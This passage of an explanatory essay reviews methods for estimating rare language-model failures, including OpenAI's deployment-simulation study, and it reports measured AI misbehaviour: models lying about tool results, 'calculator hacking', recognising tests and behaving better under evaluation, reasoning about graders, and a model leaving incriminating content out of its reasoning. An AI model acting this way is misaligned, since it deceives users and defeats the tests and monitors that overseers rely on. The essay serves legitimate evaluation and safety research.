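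Yang and colleagues checked these estimates using the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token at each step of an ordinary response, including the tokens it doesn't pick. In each response, they added up the target token's probabilities until it appeared, then averaged these sums over many responses to get the rate at which the token appears at least once. This works even if the token never appears in the sample, and the standard error for the rarest tokens was only about 1%.

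The shortcut is possible because the event is so simple. An agent's next-token probabilities don't directly give the probability that it will delete a database. The training was also unusually easy to direct, since the researchers could raise the probability of the exact token they were looking for. The savings were much smaller for three-token combinations, at most 35-fold when the order mattered and 11-fold when it didn't, though these combinations were also less rare. For the most common combination, which appeared in 0.66% of responses, the method used about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling.

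Results on harmful responses are more modest. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier 2026 method by Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to estimate harmful-output rates of around one in 10,000. That method starts from examples of the failure, which are hard to find when the failure is much rarer.

### Models before and after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model to remove a fault and then need to know how much of it remains. The main example in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) is Qwen3-8B, an open model fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret codes securely. It still occasionally writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. A test of 2,000 responses from each version usually finds no failures in either, so it can't show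 whether the fine-tuning helped.

ALE requires both versions of the model and their full next-token probabilities. It uses the difference between them to construct a series of related models, some of which fail often. The evaluator picks one that fails often, labels up to about 1,000 of its responses, and uses those labels to estimate the original failure rate.

One way of working back is to weight each failure, as before. The other is to extrapolate along the series. Counting failures gives the rate *P* at the chosen model. The slope *s* of its logarithm is the average, over the sampled failures, of how fast each one's log probability changes along the series. If the target model is a distance *d* away, the estimate is:

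ln P(target) = ln P(chosen model) − s × d

This assumes that the log failure rate follows a straight line all the way to the target, a pattern that was observed in the models tested but may not always hold.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with separate direct measurements, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked down to rates of about one in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of labelled responses. This range is less extreme than Yang's, but the failures are closer to those a developer would care about.

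### Splitting a rare event into steps

An evaluator can also reach a rare failure in stages without modifying the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do this in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by pausing responses partway through and using more of the budget on those that look likely to end in failure.

Suppose a program starts 1,000 responses, each standing for 0.1% of the model's behaviour. After a few words, 990 look harmless and ten look as if they might turn toxic. The program makes 500 copies from each group, and the model continues them all. The 500 suspicious copies together still stand for 1% of the model's behaviour, so each counts for 0.002%. If five of them turn toxic and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary responses would have had only about a 10% chance of including any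 failure.

The estimate is unbiased however the program groups the responses, because copying preserves each group's total weight. A poor grouping only makes it noisier. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal representations to judge which partial responses look suspicious, so the evaluator needs access to these representations but doesn't have to train anything. They report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on safety tasks with both small and large models. The evaluator can also reuse the same responses after changing the definition of a failure, whereas a copy of the model trained to produce one kind of failure may be useless for another. I expect splitting to help least with failures that depend on a single late word, because the earlier words would give no warning.

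*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to prompts instead of responses, and requires only sending prompts and reading the responses. The method uses a separate language model to turn random numbers into prompts, and scores each response for severity, for example by its length. It keeps the prompts with the most severe responses, searches for similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats this with a higher threshold each time. If 10% of prompts pass each of three thresholds, and 20 of the last 100 prompts reach the target severity, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

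They applied this to ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested all twelve for extremely long responses, and the open models for repetitive ones as well. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations, whereas 200 ordinary samples would usually miss anything much rarer than one in 200. The method needs a severity score that rises gradually, such as response length, so it doesn't suit all-or-nothing failures such as deleting a database.

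The prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical procedure, so they may not resemble anything a user would write. Eshra and colleagues found that the estimates varied substantially with the model used to generate the prompts, and they warn against treating them as rates in deployment. The estimates are more useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

| Method | What is random | What the evaluator needs |
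|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The input | The weights and the exact input distribution |
| Yang and colleagues | The response to one prompt | The weights and a training signal related to the failure |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | The response | Next-token probabilities from before and after fine-tuning |
| Liu and colleagues | The response to one prompt | Partial responses and internal representations |
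| Eshra and colleagues | The input | Responses and a graded severity score |

### Forecasting the worst query

A query that produces a harmful response once in 1,000 tries will almost always look safe if it is tried only once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each test query's failure probability, either by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability of one specific harmful output. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast how likely the worst query in a larger deployment is to cause a failure.

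The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It first converts each failure probability *p* to a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least *s* is roughly a straight line:

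ln(share) = a × s + b

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for *s*, and convert *s* back to a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a failure probability p of at least 0.01%, and the worst query has a p of 0.1%. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so going from the worst of 100 queries to the worst of 1,000 multiplies −ln p by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, −ln p falls to about 3.89 for the worst of 100,000 queries, which means that query would fail about 2% of the time.

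The forecast is sensitive to the few test queries with the highest failure probabilities. If the worst test query had a failure probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 2% to about 6%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the problem remains.

Small risks from many individual queries can add up to a large total risk. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total by simulating queries from the test results and the fitted tail.

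### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, the researchers sent requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used the results of 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries.

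The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of these large errors probably involved probabilities too small to matter, since the average errors in the probabilities were below two percentage points. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit, and a low forecast could lead to an unsafe release.

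In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

These estimates assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past traffic or a small beta test, but they didn't test what happens when the distributions differ. They can differ because attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it.

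The forecasts also covered deployments only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and the experiments did not directly test whether the line stays straight that far. Suppose one query in ten million always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of including such a query, and the ten highest scores may not reveal that it exists. A deployment with 100 million queries would receive about ten of them.

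### Precise estimates that miss a type of failure

Weighted estimates have a similar weakness. Suppose a model fails in two ways, one at a rate of one in ten million responses and the other nine times as often, so the total failure rate is one in a million. A modified copy produces the first type of failure in half of its responses but the second in only one in a million. In 1,000 samples from the copy, the evaluator will see about 500 failures of the first type and almost certainly none of the second. The weighted estimate will be about one in ten million, with an apparent standard error of about 3%, but the true rate is ten times as high.

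The estimate is correct only on average over many runs, as it was with the prompts that the selection program wrongly scored as safe. In about one run in 1,000, the second type appears and the estimate is about 900 times the true rate.

Yang and colleagues say that the weights in a sample can't show that it covers failures nobody has observed. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, measures how evenly the weights are spread, so it can look excellent even when the sample misses those failures. ALE provides some evidence that this problem is real. Weighting was more accurate than extrapolation for short expressions, where failures take a single form. For longer functions, where failures take several forms that the modified models didn't always reproduce, weighting sometimes made large errors that extrapolation avoided.

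If the estimator in the release decision always misses the more common type of failure in unsafe systems, those systems look just like acceptable ones. A developer who trusts an estimator nominally accurate to within a factor of ten then loses 8.4 compared with having no estimate. With a nominal accuracy of a factor of three, the loss grows to 11.6 because the developer releases the unsafe system more confidently.

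An evaluator can check whether the modified copy produces every type of failure the red team has found. They can also build several copies in different ways and see whether the estimates agree. Combining a weighted estimate with a tail forecast may also help, since the two rely on different assumptions. These checks cannot rule out a type of failure that every method misses.

A failure rate measured on one prompt is also a poor guide to the rate in deployment, which is an average over all the prompts that users send. The prompt studied might cause a failure once in a billion responses, while one prompt in 100,000 causes a failure 10% of the time. The overall rate is then about one in a million, and nearly all the failures come from prompts the evaluator didn't study. Repeating the work for many prompts takes a lot of computation with Yang's method, which used 38,400 responses to train each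 copy in the main tests. Jones and colleagues deal with the variation between prompts directly, and suggest that importance sampling could reduce the computation needed to measure each query.

### Which estimator is best depends on the cost of errors

Researchers who compare these methods have to decide how bad each error is. Relative mean squared error, a standard choice, counts an estimate of zero as an error of 1 and an estimate ten times too high as an error of 81. It can therefore make a method that usually reports far too low a rate look better than it is. Yang and colleagues instead report how many orders of magnitude contain 95% of the errors.

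Wu and Hilton used a loss that punishes underestimates more. With *p* for the true rate and *q* for the estimate, it is:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which search methods often return because they find no failing input. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known true probabilities, which a developer with a real system wouldn't have.

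*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The losses are "proper", meaning that an estimator minimizes its expected loss by reporting its actual estimate. The paper uses these losses to compare Wu and Hilton's methods with a new one, which applies splitting to the model's internal states instead of its text.

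The ranking depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates relative to overestimates. When it penalized both about equally, the new method beat the strongest existing one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining internal states could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that a cautious auditor looking for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates, while a developer worried about false alarms may prefer the less biased one.

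A developer who knows the size of a bias can also correct for it. If a method's estimates are consistently three times the true rate, dividing them by three makes them accurate, so a consistent bias does less harm than errors that vary from case to case. Parulekar and Liu found that the methods that overestimate also had less variation between target tokens, which makes correction more promising. But working out the correction requires similar failures with known rates, and so far the rarest failures with known rates are mostly single tokens in small models.

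## Replaying real conversations instead of hand-picked prompts

A developer with millions of users can test a new model on conversations those users had with the old one. This is operational testing applied to chatbots, and the results from a random sample of conversations need no reweighting.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations to forecast how OpenAI's models would behave after release. They also made forecasts from Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave, and compared both kinds of forecast with what actually happened.

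### How the simulation works

The method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grading model labels the replies for each tracked category of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
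5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For example, if the grader flags 50 of 200,000 simulated replies as harassment, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so the earlier replies in a long conversation still come from the old model. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

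The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories, including disallowed content (such as hate) and misaligned behaviour (such as inventing a tool's results). They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but made those for the earlier models retrospectively.

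### Predicting whether failures become more common

Challenging Prompts cover nine categories of disallowed content. Across three model changes, that gives 27 cases in which each method could predict whether a failure would become more or less common.

| Change in the real failure rate | Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
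| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Williams and colleagues emphasise the top row, where the simulation was right in 92% of cases and Challenging Prompts in 54%. With only 13 cases, the exact 95% intervals are 64% to 99.8% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for Challenging Prompts. These intervals assume the cases are independent, although the same categories recur from one release to the next.

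The intervals overlap, but a paired comparison is more sensitive because both methods were tested on the same 13 cases. The simulation was right and Challenging Prompts was wrong in five cases, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

To see what this accuracy is worth, suppose a developer has to decide whether to build an extra safeguard for one category of failure. The safeguard is worth building only if that failure will become more common, which is as likely as not. Building an unnecessary safeguard and omitting a necessary one are equally harmful, so a forecast's value depends on how many mistakes it prevents. Without a forecast, the developer is wrong half the time. A forecast that is right 92% of the time prevents an average of 42 mistakes per 100 such decisions, while one that is right 54%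 of the time prevents only 4.

Across the 95% intervals, the value of the simulation could be between 0.14 and 0.50, and the value of Challenging Prompts could be between −0.25 and 0.31. The −0.25 applies to a developer who follows forecasts that are usually wrong.

The value of 0.04 is probably too low for Challenging Prompts. Three of their six misses were in the extremism category, where every model passed every prompt, and the researchers counted a tie as a wrong prediction. A developer who saw a tie would know that the test had provided no information and could toss a coin instead. Counting those ties as coin tosses raises the value to about 0.15.

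The simulation's three successes on extremism are also uncertain. Its forecasts for those cases ranged from 0.7 to 1.9 flagged replies per 100,000. If each simulation used about 200,000 conversations, that means between one and three flagged replies, so one more or one fewer could have changed the prediction. If we treat the extremism cases as coin tosses for both methods, the simulation is worth about 0.31 and Challenging Prompts 0.15.

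The ties show a weakness of a fixed set of chosen prompts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, its published safety report, lists perfect extremism scores for three earlier models. The prompts had become so easy that they missed a rise in the real rate from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Violent wrongdoing (helping with violent crime) is a clearer case of hand-picked prompts misleading the developer. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 and the simulated rate fell from 26.1 to 14.3, but the failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. The two methods disagreed in the same way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation again got the direction of the change right.

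The 92% also has a selection problem, because it covers only the 13 cases where the real rate turned out to change a lot, and nobody knows before release which cases those will be. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 74% of the time and Challenging Prompts 59%, which makes them worth 0.24 and 0.09.

A developer could instead consider only large *predicted* changes. By the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10, for a value of about 0.33. I think this is the fairest figure for someone deciding what to do before release, although it too comes from few cases.

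### Predicting the failure rate

A developer can also forecast a new model's failure rates by assuming they will be the same as the old model's. This costs nothing, and the simulation didn't clearly beat it. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
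| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was excellent on lying about tools, which became three times as common. It was at its worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was a large fall, but the real rate tripled and ended up 21 times as high as predicted. (Calculator hacking has no Challenging Prompts, so this miss isn't among the 13 cases above.)

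Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered a test of whether the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change. For a forecast *p* and *K* flagged replies out of *N*, the score was:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation scored better than a forecast of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). These results don't support the claim that the simulation is better overall. Calculator hacking contributed heavily to the result, but the simulation's average would still have been slightly worse without it.

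The researchers report that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

This split is less informative than it looks, because the researchers defined the groups by how far off a forecast of no change is. That forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category of the first group, and by less in every category of the second. Almost any competing forecast would therefore compare better against it in the first group than in the second.

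OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports that the simulation's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the releases. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change, and both were off by a median factor of about 1.5. The simulation was off by more than a factor of two in five categories, compared with seven for the no-change forecast, but its worst error was about four times as large as the no-change forecast's worst error.

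The simulation did better against rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. To turn a score on those prompts into a real failure rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

ln(real rate) = α × ln(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

The estimates of α and β were based on only three earlier models, so some of the resulting errors come from a lack of data and would have occurred with any kind of prompt. For extremism, where all three models had perfect scores, the estimated rate for GPT-5.4 was 0.1 per 100,000, and the real rate was 4.6.

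The simulation was closer to the real rate in six of the nine categories. How strong the evidence is depends on which version of the analysis we use:

| Version | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|
| Forecasts from 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.135 |
| Forecasts from 20 April, after changes to the simulation | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors found once the outcomes were known | 0.047 |

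Williams and colleagues changed the simulation after GPT-5.4's release to make it more realistic, but report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. They then found a mistake that had worsened the Challenging Prompts estimates. They say the final result shouldn't count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05.

They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, but the only forecasts they made before release did not beat Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin. By April the company had also been running the model for weeks and could have learned something about its behaviour without opening the validation data.

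### Imperfect simulation and shifted traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce how the model runs in the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. To separate these, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old traffic / simulated rate on new traffic) × (simulated rate on new traffic / real rate)

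The first ratio measures the effect of shifted traffic, because only the conversations differ. The second measures the effect of imperfect simulation, because the conversations come from the same deployment. The two errors can partly or fully cancel. For example, the forecast is right if shifted traffic doubles the estimate and imperfect simulation halves it.

Most of the largest errors came from imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so imperfect simulation must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product. They have since fixed this, but the paper contains no ChatGPT forecast made with the corrected software.

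Changes in traffic did little harm here, but the test was fairly easy because the old conversations ended in January, the new ones began in March, and most people probably used ChatGPT for similar things in both periods. Even so, the typical category's failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should perhaps have sampled only the most recent conversations.

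Old conversations can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet. If a new model can control a user's browser and the old one couldn't, the sample contains no browser tasks, however large it is, so finding no failures in it puts no upper bound on how often browser tasks go wrong. The researchers warn against treating their results as evidence that the method can handle large changes in a model's capabilities.

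Agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, are harder to simulate. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to predict. The researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

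They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A detector model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A better detector might still find differences, but GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates were also similar to its real ones.

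### Tests that models recognise as tests

Hand-picked prompts can also mislead because they look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real users. The developer would then measure the wrong behaviour, even if the prompts matched real use in topic and difficulty. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to judge whether a conversation was real or a test. They also checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

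| | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests | 99.99–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

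Suppose the unsafe chatbot in the release example fails in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test conversations, it will pass a 300-conversation test about 97% of the time. An acceptable chatbot with a tenth of the failure rate will pass almost always, so a clean result is almost no evidence of safety. If the developer instead replays 300 real conversations and the chatbot takes only 5% of them to be tests, the unsafe chatbot will pass about 6% of the time and the acceptable one about 75%. A clean result then divides the odds that the chatbot is unsafe by about 13, which is enough for release.

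This is the worst case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one during the test, or may not change its behaviour if it does. But automated monitors judged that reasoning about tests influenced the model's decisions much more in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain why the simulation predicted better than Challenging Prompts, because those are also real user prompts. OpenAI notes that its tests based on real traffic don't have a problem with evaluation awareness. A developer can therefore find difficult cases that don't look artificial by choosing them from real conversations.

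A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked which simulated conversations trigger test awareness in the model, and whether those are also the ones that matter most for safety. A 5% average would be much less reassuring if that 5% included most of the dangerous situations. Someone replied that tool errors and other surprises are one trigger, which might also explain why awareness was slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so the conversations that trigger awareness may overlap with those that matter for safety.

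The problem has become more pressing with newer models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo, as quoted in Transformer, did not consider the model's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the model recognised the tests so often.

### A public substitute for private conversations

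OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations private, but outside evaluators can replay WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better. In the decision where the odds are even and both mistakes are equally bad, a forecast that accurate is worth about 0.14, roughly the same as Challenging Prompts if we treat their ties as coin tosses.

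*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts made from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 also produced calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, even though the models in the original conversations didn't have this fault.

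Forecast errors for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. WildChat is therefore reasonable for estimating how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but poor for estimating how often an agent lies about its work.

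Graders use a model's private reasoning to detect misaligned behaviour, but outsiders usually can't read it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the average error across misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning expressed doubt.

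Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, the two rankings agreed very closely, with a correlation of 0.97. Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, so the agreement could mean that ordinary conversations provide some evidence about serious risks. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both scores may instead mostly reflect common problems like made-up facts and poorly judged refusals.

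The paper acknowledges that its judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured other OpenAI models. Using a different judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI. A judge from another company would have been a better check.

### How much weight the study can bear

OpenAI developed the method, chose the comparison, wrote the graders and tested its own models. Publishing the forecasts and the failed hypothesis makes the study more credible than most company reports, but only OpenAI can check the results against the private conversations.

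Like the simulation, the check after release excludes business customers, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. Someone planning to misuse the model might well prefer a temporary chat. A forecast can therefore match the real rate in the included conversations and still be badly wrong about the rest.

The forecast and the measured failure rate also depend on the same grader. If it wrongly flags 20 of every 100,000 harmless replies, both rates will be 20 per 100,000 for a model that never fails. The forecast will look perfect, although every reported failure is false. OpenAI had validated the graders in earlier work, but the agreement between forecast and outcome is not further evidence that they are accurate.

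Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal its intentions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A fall in the measured rate of deception could therefore mean that the model deceives less or that the grader misses more of its deception.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real success. The automated audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but the researchers already knew about the problem when they ran it. They also predicted that GPT-5.4's real conversations would contain no new kind of misalignment more common than about 3 in 100,000, and an audit of about 700,000 conversations found none. That conclusion assumes the audit notices any behaviour that appears at least ten times. Detecting calculator hacking, a single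 fairly common behaviour, can't establish that.

Replaying real conversations can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI says the limit in its experiments is about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, and they recommend keeping red teams and other targeted tests for such failures.

OpenAI still uses both kinds of test. For Astra, it replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. A kind of failure that never appeared in those tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks (the 95% confidence limit). Astra's system card also includes results on Challenging Prompts, with a warning that the error rates on those prompts don't represent average traffic.

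Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have replicated the study. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% and 54% figures without mentioning that they come from 13 cases. The closest outside work is probably *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the bank Nubank screens candidate customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. The simulations exposed broken tool calls and a faulty server configuration, but Nubank relies on live tests with customers to decide what to deploy.
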